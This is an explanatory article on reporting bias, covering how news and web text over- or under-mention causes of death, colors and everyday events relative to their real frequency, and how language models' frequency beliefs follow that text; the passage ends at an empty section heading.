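# How language models' beliefs about frequency follow what is written instead of what happens

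## What does it mean for a model's beliefs to follow text instead of the world?

Large language models get most of their information about the world from text that people wrote, and people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. News outlets report murders, for example, but seldom report deaths from kidney failure. This mismatch between frequency in text and frequency in the world is called *reporting bias*. It can distort a model's answer when a user asks how common a disease is. It can also distort a story or medical advice that depends on such a frequency without mentioning it.

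Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes with the number of articles that mentioned each cause, and found that terrorism's share of New York Times coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths. Heart disease and cancer together caused 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage across three news outlets. Some of the terrorism articles may be about attacks abroad or in earlier years, so the ratio may not reflect only how reporters treated those 16 deaths. A learner that only counted mentions would not distinguish these articles from ones about the 2023 deaths.

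### The reporting-rate formula

The *base rate* of a thing is how often it occurs in a stated population and period. Its *textual salience* is how often a body of text mentions it, and its *reporting rate* is the number of mentions per real occurrence. Breathing has a very high base rate but a very low reporting rate because, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains, it is too obvious to be worth communicating. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) questioned the practice, then common among researchers who extracted knowledge from text, of treating how often people write about something as a reflection of how often it happens.

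If p is the base rate and r the reporting rate, then

share of x in text = p(x)r(x) / Σ p(y)r(y),

where the sum runs over all the alternatives y, including x itself.

In an invented country, 10,000 people die, 9,500 from cause A and 500 from cause B. Cause A gets 1 mention per 100 deaths and cause B gets 40, so A gets 95 mentions in total and B gets 200. Cause B therefore accounts for 5% of deaths but about 68% of mentions.

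Only the ratio between reporting rates matters. If writers mentioned every cause ten times as often, the shares would stay the same, and if all causes had the same reporting rate, r would cancel and the text would match the world. In the newspaper figures, homicide got 43 times more New York Times coverage than its share of deaths, so the reporting rate for terrorism was more than 400 times that for homicide. A reader who knew that newspapers dwell on violence, and discounted all violent deaths equally, would still badly misjudge the balance between homicide and terrorism.

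### How text gets into a model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. In *pretraining*, developers run it over a very large body of text, the *pretraining corpus*, and adjust its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually followed. Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that the model's probabilities come to approximate the distribution of tokens in the training data. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that completions would also match the world only if the corpus consisted solely of faithful reports of events in their true proportions, which in the formula's terms means equal reporting rates.

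A model's answers need not follow the number of mentions, because a corpus also contains mortality tables and encyclopedia articles that give percentages. A model could in principle take the rate of cause B from one such table and disregard a thousand news stories. How much the number of mentions affects its answers is an empirical question.

Pretraining produces a *base model*. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they train it on examples of instructions with good responses and usually also reward it for responses that people or automatic checks prefer. Wagner and Abend observe that these rewards apply to individual responses, never to a distribution of them. The model therefore gets the most reward by giving the best response every time, and only a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model limits this tendency.

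### Three readings of a belief

A model's "beliefs" here are the frequencies implied by its behavior. The frequencies implied before it receives any specific evidence are its *implicit prior*. Using the word "belief" this way doesn't assume that models have minds. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence, and they warn that the usual techniques might fail to measure them even if they exist.

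There is some evidence that "belief" is a useful word for describing language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They inferred a single hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. A model's answers can be consistent in this way even if the belief behind them is false.

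Researchers measure these beliefs in three ways. One is to look at next-token probabilities. In an example from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana and offers A for yes and B for no. If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, its implied rate of use is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. The calculation ignores the remaining probability, which is on tokens that don't answer the question.

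Researchers can't see these probabilities for many commercial models, but they can ask the same question many times and count the answers, which gives a *sampled distribution*. Even with 100 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used each answer to generate the next question. They told GPT-4 a man's age, asked it to predict his lifespan, drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and asked again. If the model treats each age roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, the influence of the starting age fades over a dozen rounds, and the predictions come to follow the model's implicit prior about lifespans.

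The remaining way is simply to ask for the number. The reply is the model's *stated estimate*.

These readings can differ without any of them being wrong. Wagner and Abend show why with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that completes a sentence about the toss reproduces how people write about coins, and models already lean towards "heads". A model that has to predict the toss should answer "heads" every time, since that answer is the most likely to be right. The correct answer is 70% only when the question asks for the probability of heads.

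Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran much the same experiment on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Because the prompt contained the split, this result doesn't test the model's knowledge of the world, but it shows that repeated answers can completely hide information in the prompt. They also used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to supply the knowledge itself. Compared with the real responses, a single described distribution had less than half the error of pooled answers from simulated respondents.

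There isn't enough evidence to treat the stated estimate as the real belief and the rest as noise. Smolin and Wilder did find that stated probabilities measured their hidden number fairly well, especially in capable models. But *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared stated distributions with sampling in 120 settings and found that stated distributions matched the spread of human opinion better, while sampling was better at predicting the majority answer. And a user who asks for one fictional patient receives a sample, however good an estimate the model would have stated.

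### Comparing world, corpus and model

A model's error is evidence that its belief follows text only if the error matches the corpus, so a test has to measure the world, the corpus and the model's answers. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) reports that people asked about the color of penguins most often choose black, whereas the top color in Wikipedia is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species with its own entry. A model that answers "blue" has followed the text, but one that answers "green" is wrong for some other reason.

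*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compares the links between diseases and demographic groups in pretraining text with the models' outputs and with actual prevalence in the United States. Most studies lack one of these three. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) makes a similar comparison for GPT-4 but has to use stand-in datasets, since developers rarely disclose what they trained on. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measures how often words occur together in each model's own pretraining corpus and finds that the model's stereotyped choices correlate with those counts, but its benchmarks score a preference for stereotypes and include no real-world frequencies to compare against.

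Even all three measurements together can mislead. Suppose we split the invented cause A in two, so that a new cause C makes up 5% of deaths, as B does, but gets only 1 mention per 100 deaths.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of mentions | 30.5% | 67.8% | 1.7% |
| A model that guesses evenly | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A model that has the true shares but always gives the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |

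The model that guesses evenly has learned nothing from the corpus, yet it errs in the same direction as the text on both A and B. A study that only correlated the model's errors with the corpus's errors could mistake this for distortion inherited from the text, because both sets of errors are calculated by subtracting the same base rate. Comparing B with C gives better evidence because they are equally common. If a model rates B far above C, the difference comes from something other than the death rates, and the obvious candidate is how often the text mentions each one.

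### Rival explanations

Ignorance is another possible explanation for a model's errors. An ignorant model may guess evenly among the possible answers, or it may know the national average and give it for every age group and region. Plečko and colleagues use both patterns as baselines when they score models on population statistics.

*Concentration* is the tendency to give the most common answer more often than it occurs in the world. The last row of the table is an extreme case. Concentration makes rare things appear too seldom in a model's answers, while reporting bias makes the rare things that make good stories appear too often, so the two can have opposite effects. They can also combine. If the text has already made B the top answer, concentration pushes its share from 68% towards 100%. Comparing a model's samples with its stated estimate helps to distinguish the two.

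Post-training may also introduce errors that were not in the corpus, which researchers can test for by comparing an assistant with its base model. Jang and colleagues did this for OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of its training. They found that its samples moved further from the requested distribution at each stage of post-training, though the base model was not a reliable sampler either. Post-training can also change which answer a model favors. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, one base model's most likely choice was 17, with probability 0.178, while its instruction-tuned version chose 15 with probability 0.993. Random numbers have little to do with real frequencies, though, and post-training seems to change less when the subject is closer to the world. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* finds that post-training largely preserves the link between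 stereotypes and corpus counts, and Plečko and colleagues found no substantial change in their scores after instruction tuning.

Sometimes a model's answers differ from real frequencies because of how the prompt is worded. A user who asks for a description of a nurse is arguably asking for a typical nurse, so describing a woman every time is defensible. It would be wrong if the user had asked for a nurse drawn at random from the workforce. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for a subtler effect of wording in *Exploring Value Biases*. They asked GPT-4 for the average amount of some everyday thing, then for the ideal amount, then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average. But many of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including an implausible 3.7 for the calories a person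 eats in a day. A habit of answering with about 3 would by itself put the number on the ideal side in many categories. The study is therefore better evidence that wording changes the measurement than that models drift towards an ideal.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that assigns 80% to each of ten claims is calibrated on those claims if eight are true and overconfident if only five are. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a model gives 90% to an event that happens and 20% to one that doesn't, its score is (0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

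Calibration and the Brier score measure different things. In the invented country, a model that gives a 5% chance that B was the cause for every death is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.05. It could still get a lower (better) score by distinguishing likely victims of B from unlikely ones. A model that took its 68% from the text would score about 0.44, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

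Post-training appears to harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and instruction-tuned models as worse, even where their accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, on average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and worsened the Brier score by 6.5%. Wagner and Abend object to one common way of measuring calibration, which treats the probability that a model produces an answer as its confidence in that answer. They argue that if training teaches a model to give its best guess every time, the probability that it gives that guess should be higher than the probability that the guess is right, so calling the gap a calibration failure is a category error. Their objection does not apply to estimates the model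 states, which they concede are also often poorly calibrated, though less so than estimates taken from token probabilities.

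## How far does writing misstate frequencies, and can a learner correct for it?

In the available counts, some reporting rates differ by a factor of thousands. Gordon and Van Durme counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text that Google had collected by 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appears about 15 times as often as "was on time". They also ran Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims. It produced the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times.

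For vehicle crashes they had real figures to compare with the text. The last column here divides mentions by crashes.

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years, other countries and films, so these rates are rough. Still, a plane crash gets something like 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

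### Why people report some things more than others

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow a *maxim of quantity*, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Gordon and Van Durme use it to explain that people write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil" because listeners already assume that a pencil is yellow.

A learner can't correct for misstated frequencies just by marking down everything unusual, because what people write about depends on what matters to them as well as what surprises them. They report unsurprising things they care about, so an account of a forest fire will mention the houses that burned and probably not the chipmunks. They also leave out unusual things that don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. Hair color shows both influences. "Brown hair" appears more often than "red hair" in the web text, about 595,000 times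 to 383,000, because writers describing a person often mention hair even when it is ordinary. But red hair is still mentioned far more often relative to how common it is.

Reporting rates also depend on who is writing. Sports pages report more games than crimes, and people write "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Rates can also vary within one cause of death. *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors*, a study from India, used interviews about 155 suicides and found that newspapers had covered 39% of them. Estimated coverage ran from 29% in Tamil Nadu to 47% in Uttar Pradesh, and was higher for farmers and salaried employees. With so few deaths, the uncertainty ranges for the states overlap, so the differences may be partly chance.

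### Causes of death in the news

News organizations have their own reason to neglect common events. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data points out that a headline about it would be the same each day. Its analysis covered the 12 leading causes of death in the United States in 2023 plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of deaths that year. The researchers searched everything that the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News published online in 2023, and counted an article only if it used terms for the cause more than once. They repeated the search on a collection of over 200 American news sources.

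| | Share of deaths | New York Times | Fox News | Over 200 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Cancer | 26.6% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Stroke | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Drug overdose | 1.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| Homicide | 1.0% | 41.9% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | 18.2% | 11.0% | 8.9% |

News outlets with opposing politics misstate the frequency of different causes of death in much the same way, so adding more newspapers to a corpus won't average out the distortion.

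Some of the exact figures depend on how the researchers counted. Their code, which Our World in Data has published, rounds terrorism's share of deaths up to 0.001% before dividing. Without the rounding, the New York Times ratio would be about 26,000 instead of 18,000. The search terms for homicide include words such as "assault" and "domestic violence", so the count includes violence that killed nobody. Our World in Data also deliberately counts articles on related subjects, so an article about insulin prices counts as coverage of diabetes.

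The rule about repeated mentions matters more for language models, because a pretraining corpus includes passing mentions too. Under that rule, the New York Times ran 54 times as many articles on homicide as on stroke. Counting every article with at least one mention lowers the ratio to 16, partly because obituaries often name a cause of death without discussing it. The distortion is still very large, since stroke killed about seven times as many people as homicide, but the published shares probably overstate how distorted the same newspaper would be as training data.

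Calvin Isch's 2025 study, *Death in the news*, covers a much longer period. It matches monthly deaths from 14 risks with articles from major American publishers between 1999 and 2020. The Computational Social Science Lab's *Mortality risks blog* puts the number of articles at 823,406. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, but there were 36 for each death from terrorism. A terrorism death got about 12,000 times as many articles as a death from heart disease. The same calculation on the New York Times figures for 2023 gives a ratio of about 275,000. The two studies searched differently, but much of the gap is probably because very few people died of terrorism in the United States in 2023, while newspapers kept writing about it.

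Reporting rates change over time, and Isch found that changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Alzheimer's coverage roughly followed Alzheimer's deaths, but cancer coverage was unrelated to cancer deaths. A learner that had worked out the reporting rates for one decade therefore couldn't safely apply them to the next.

The mismatch also appears when deaths are sorted by underlying cause, such as smoking or poor diet, instead of by disease. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* found a rank correlation of −0.02, practically zero, between the number of deaths from each cause and its media attention. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 and got the least attention of any cause on the list.

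News outlets aren't trying to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Our World in Data doesn't think they should, though it would like the gap to be smaller. It says that a newspaper full of stories about kidney failure would soon go out of business, and admits that its own articles don't match the scale of the world's problems either. Isch is more critical and wants outlets to give chronic illness much more attention. Who is right makes no difference to a learner, because an article can be worth publishing and still be poor evidence of how often something happens.

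### Do people's judgments follow the news?

People read this coverage too, and for decades psychologists have taught that it misleads them. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people died each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate undramatic ones, such as diabetes. In the newspapers they checked, homicide got 9.6 times as many reports as suicide, though it was 23% less common, and 19 of the causes never appeared. Other writers used the study as a standard illustration of the *availability heuristic*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1973 idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

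The original 1978 study never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic causes of death differently from undramatic ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the 1978 data and on the only two replications that had measured both judgments and media coverage, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. Pachur ranked the causes by actual deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates, then measured how far the ranks differed. The results are Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

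Coverage clearly favored dramatic causes of death, with a Bayes factor above 2,400 across the three datasets. People's estimates showed the famous bias toward them in the 1978 data (a factor of about 8) but not in the replications, and the combined evidence was about 7 to 1 in favor of no difference. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates (a factor of about 120). Pachur suggests that people discount examples from the media because they know where those examples came from.

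This is a serious problem for the textbook account, but the evidence is limited. The three studies had 74, 45 and 85 participants, and ranks don't show exaggeration that leaves the order unchanged. Someone could believe that homicide is ten times as common as it is and still correctly rank it below stroke. The news may also have more influence on beliefs about national trends, which few people could learn from their acquaintances. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, according to Our World in Data, most Americans said that there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over the period.

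Errors that resemble news coverage do not always come from it. A British study, *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, found that people underestimated cancer and cardiovascular disease as causes of avoidable death and overestimated injuries, infections and drugs. It suggests media coverage as a possible explanation, but people who were unsure and kept all their guesses near the middle would make the same errors.

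If Pachur is right, people correct for the news by relying on a better sample, their own acquaintances. A language model has none, so after pretraining any correction has to come from something else in the text.

### What mention counts cannot reveal

Better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe what a model would learn if it predicted its corpus perfectly. If z is a text and w is what a speaker believes about the world, the model learns

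p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w),

where the sum runs over all the possible beliefs. Here p(w) is the probability that someone who contributed to the corpus holds belief w, and p(z | w) is the probability that such a person writes z. Who writes affects the first term, and what they think worth writing affects the second. The probability that z is true is a separate quantity, for which Merrill and colleagues use a different symbol. A perfect predictor is perfect about p(z), and for some purposes that is the right thing to learn. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a program that analyzes grammar, which needs to know how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" and has no use for how often cats meow.

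A learner needs reporting rates as well as mention counts to work out base rates. In the invented country from the previous section, cause A killed 9,500 people and got 95 mentions, while cause B killed 500 and got 200. In a second invented country, each cause killed 5,000 people, and writers mentioned A 1.9 times per 100 deaths and B 4 times. The mentions again come to 95 and 200. A learner that sees only these counts can't tell which country it is reading about, though B causes 5% of the deaths in the first country and half in the second.

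The same trick works for any set of base rates. Let s(x) be the share of mentions that x receives, and let q(x) be any guess at the base rates that gives every x a rate above zero. If writers report each x at a rate proportional to s(x)/q(x), the result matches the observed shares exactly. A larger corpus gives a more precise estimate of s(x) but does not narrow down q(x).

A learner that knew the ratio between two reporting rates could undo the distortion:

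odds of B against A in the world = odds of B against A in the text ÷ (reporting rate of B ÷ reporting rate of A).

In the first country, the odds of B to A in the text are 200 to 95, or about 2.1, and B's reporting rate is 40 times A's. Dividing 2.1 by 40 gives odds of 0.053, which matches B's true share of 5%. A learner that assumed a ratio of 20 would estimate B's share at 9.5%. Any error in the assumed ratio makes the estimated odds wrong by the same factor, and for terrorism and heart disease, two careful studies imply ratios that differ by a factor of more than 20.

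### Where the missing information could come from

All this applies only to counts of mentions, and a corpus also contains published statistics. But training a model to predict text doesn't make it reconcile a mortality table with the news. A perfect predictor would correctly predict the table's proportions in a document that looks like a mortality table, and the news's proportions in one that looks like a newspaper. Its answer to a question would depend on which kind of document the question resembles. Statistics also exist only for things that somebody has counted, and no agency records how often people drop glasses.

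Writers sometimes indicate how often something happens. Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, used simple patterns in text to sort everyday events into frequency categories. From "I hadn't slept in days", for example, a program can learn that people normally sleep at least daily. Such a sentence is more informative than any number of mentions of sleep because it includes a time scale. The results are coarse and apply only to people who do the activity at all. A pattern might show that authors write a book every few years, but not how many people are authors.

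Other sentences imply what is normal without stating it. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" would be odd if dropped glasses usually stayed intact. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for such constructions, but a program can learn from them only that dropped glasses often break, not what percentage do. Some of the constructions also have reporting bias, since people write "the plane that crashed" more often than "the plane that landed".

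A learner could also use what writers leave out. Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University based on the observation that a writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but will mention it if the person was born in Egypt. A program that counted only stated birthplaces might therefore produce the result that most Canadians were born abroad. It could instead treat a missing birthplace as evidence that the person was born in Canada, but only with a correct account of why writers mention some facts and omit others.

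### What a theory of speakers can recover

Merrill and colleagues show how much such an account can achieve. They assume that speakers balance the information a sentence gives a listener against the effort of saying it, and that repeating known information is worth nothing. They then ask whether a perfect predictor's probabilities reveal *entailment*, the relation between two sentences when the second is true in every situation where the first is. They prove that x entails y exactly when

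p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop).

A speaker who has just said "John has three cats" adds no information by saying "John has at least two cats." Saying "John has at least two cats" twice adds none either. In both cases, only the effort of saying the second sentence affects whether the speaker continues, so the speaker is equally unlikely to say it instead of stopping. A learner could therefore discover that having three cats means having at least two, even if nobody had ever written that down.

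In practice this takes an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting would work for four-word sentences given about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would need about ten million times as many. A model can estimate the probability of sentences too rare to count, but the formula requires the probability that someone says y twice in a row, which almost never happens, so ordinary training does little to make that estimate accurate. Merrill and colleagues did better than chance at recovering entailment from a simple model, but it was trained on text from simulated speakers with just seven possible utterances.

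Real writers also break the central assumption. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried the test on natural text and found that it detected entailment better when flipped. People repeat important points and spell out conclusions that follow from what they have said, so a redundant sentence may be more likely than a new one. A learner that relied on the original assumption would tend to get the answer backwards. The same could happen to a learner that corrected base rates using a wrong theory of what people bother to mention.

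Even with ideal speakers, the theorem doesn't supply base rates, because it holds for any p(w) that gives every possible belief nonzero probability. Two groups of writers could disagree completely about how common cause B is, and their texts would still show the same entailments. The result does show that text can teach a model more than what people explicitly say. But a similar proof for base rates would need to assume how interested speakers are in each subject, which is most of what a reporting rate measures.

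### Learning a frequency from scattered reports

Even if all events were reported at the same rate, a model might not be able to work out a frequency from separate reports that never state it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*, using invented coins with names like KLS and MPQ. They trained models on scattered results of single flips, then asked questions such as which coin to use to get heads, without showing the flips again. The models learned the biases but exaggerated them. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, every model put the probability above 90%.

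This is good evidence that a model can form a belief about a frequency from individual events, but the exaggeration complicates comparisons between a model and its corpus. The reports were accurate, so reporting bias can't explain the extra ten points. A model trained on news could overstate the frequency of a common subject for the same reason, in addition to any distortion in the news itself.

The experiment doesn't test whether a model can correct for selective reporting. Suppose someone flipped a fair coin many times and wrote down every head but only one tail in four. The reports would show 80% heads, as would a complete record of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A model trained only on these reports couldn't tell which coin had produced them.

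## Do models misjudge ordinary properties and everyday events?

Color is the clearest test of whether a model can correct for what writers choose to mention. People agree on a banana's typical color, so there is a right answer, but writers seldom state it. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books.

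### Typical colors

In an earlier test, described in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) hid the color words in Wikipedia sentences and had two models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill them in. The larger version of BERT got 56% right, and 70% after further training on similar sentences. But the answers counted as correct were Wikipedia's original words, which included oddities such as "blue cat", so a model could score well by learning the reporting bias.

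Paik and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colors. They turned the ratings into shares and classed 198 objects as having a single typical color, 208 as having a few, and 115, such as cars, as having almost any color. As reporting bias predicts, a color word came before the name of a single-color object in the digitized books about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that can be any color.

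Picking whichever color the books mention most gave the right answer for 43.9% of the single-color objects. RoBERTa, the best text-only model, got 42.9% right, even though the researchers tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object.

The ratings are better for ranking an object's colors than for estimating how common each color is. Workers chose an average of 6.2 colors per object, and lemons were rated only 73% yellow. A model that matched the ratings exactly might still be wrong about what share of lemons are yellow.

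Much larger models did far better on the same objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 colors as the next word. They tested the models with no examples and with five completed ones. The table gives the share of single-color objects for which the model gave the typical color the highest probability.

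| | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | | 43.9% | |
| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

Liu and colleagues analyzed ten errors by the largest PaLM model and considered only one a clear mistake (red picnic baskets). The examples in the prompt made a big difference to that model's answers, which suggests that it had already learned many typical colors from its training text but didn't always treat the prompt as a question about them.

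This result contradicted Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models did no better on color, shape, material or size. Most models in such earlier studies had only several hundred million parameters, too few to show the improvement.

The larger models agreed more with people, but their color rankings still followed the text almost as closely. Across all 521 objects, with five examples, the smallest PaLM model's rankings had a correlation of 0.62 with word counts and 0.53 with people's ratings. For the largest model, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.66.

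Liu and colleagues also counted colors only when they appeared within two or three words of the object, and the books they used may differ from the models' training data. Longer passages may state typical colors more often. The models may also have learned that sentences with "most" tend to name different colors from sentences about a particular banana.

### Typical colors in pictures

By 2026 some models were making the opposite mistake, reporting an object's typical color when that color was not there. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) colored in anywhere from none to all of each object in black-and-white line drawings. They asked five models and 173 people what color the object in the image was.

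When the drawing had no color, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a color in 15 to 25% of cases. People and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. None of the models invented colors for plain shapes such as pentagons, so the error came from what they had learned about the objects. When 20% of an object was filled in with its usual color, all five models named that color for most objects, while about 70% of people's answers were "white".

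Nemitz and colleagues found that the models could accurately estimate how much of a drawing was colored, so poor perception doesn't explain these errors. They also asked each model how much of an object must be, say, red for it to count as red. For objects with a strong typical color, GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its stated threshold in nearly 60% of cases. In one response, it set the threshold at 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and still answered "red".

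A text-only model that ranks green first for bananas is following the wording of its corpus. A model that calls a white apple red is making a different error, giving too much weight to a true generalization. This second error resembles concentration, because the most common answer displaces the others. The experiment can't show whether these models learned the generalization from text, because they also trained on images. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) points out a related difficulty with tests that use full-color pictures, which is that a model that gives the right color may only be reading it from the pixels.

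### Everyday events

Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models overrate rare events. They used published statistics to estimate how often Americans do various things in a lifetime, from breathing to dying. They then compared these estimates with word counts and with the scores that models gave to verbs completing phrases such as "The person is". BERT's top completion was "killed", at 7.5%. The scores of all three models tested were further from the real frequencies than the word counts were, mostly because the models overrated very rare actions.

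This is only weak evidence that the model exaggerates the bias in its corpus. Hardly anyone would continue "The person is" with "breathing", however often people breathe, and Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies. They suggest that BERT overrated dying because Wikipedia, part of its training data, has many entries on dead people.

They also tried Gordon and Van Durme's remedy of learning from sentences like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". Five models chose between two possible causes or outcomes of an event, and each choice was scored partly by how natural it sounded to say that, surprisingly, it had not happened. This lowered accuracy for four of the five models. The models often detected that two things were related, such as onions and watering eyes, but gave too little weight to the word "not".

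Later studies compare two sentences that differ as little as possible. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence:

p(sentence) = p(first token) × p(second token | first) × p(third token | first two) × …

The model gets a pair right if it gives the more plausible sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

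In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) swapped the people or things in a sentence, so that both versions contained the same words. "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible. "The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny", which is only unlikely.

| | Five language models | People |
|---|---|---|
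| Swap mostly makes the event impossible (128 pairs) | 93–98% | 100% |
| Swap mostly makes the event unlikely (129 pairs) | 74–84% | 95% |

The second row matters more for base rates, which are about how often possible things happen. Larger models did better on it, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did much worse than people. Part of the difference between the rows comes from the sentences used. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the two versions 0.78 apart when the swap made the event impossible, but only 0.38 apart when it made the event unlikely.

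### When the impossible sentence wins

A model could pass these tests without judging events, because sentences about typical events tend to contain related words. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) therefore varied possibility, typicality and relatedness separately in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. Each sentence in one set began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and had one of five endings.

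| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the rest of the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Base models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than "medication" or "stamp". But they often gave the impossible word a higher probability when it was related to the context and the possible word was not, as with "medication" and "guest". Every model that Michaelov and colleagues tested on such pairs made this error at least half the time, and average accuracy was below chance in both English and Mandarin.

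We can see why from the multiplication above. The first nine words are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel, and only the last word and the full stop can make one sentence more probable than the other. Suppose a model gives "medication" a probability of 1 in 10,000 at that point and "guest" 1 in 100,000, and that a full stop is equally likely after either. The impossible sentence is then ten times as probable as the possible one. These numbers are invented, but one would expect a text predictor to rank the words in this order, since writers mention medication near cures and diseases more often than they mention guests there.

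Michaelov and colleagues found that relatedness, typicality and word frequency each affected the models' choices. The statistical evidence was strongest for word frequency, which they flag as a possible confound. The test sets were also small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living one can do.

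### What models mention about people

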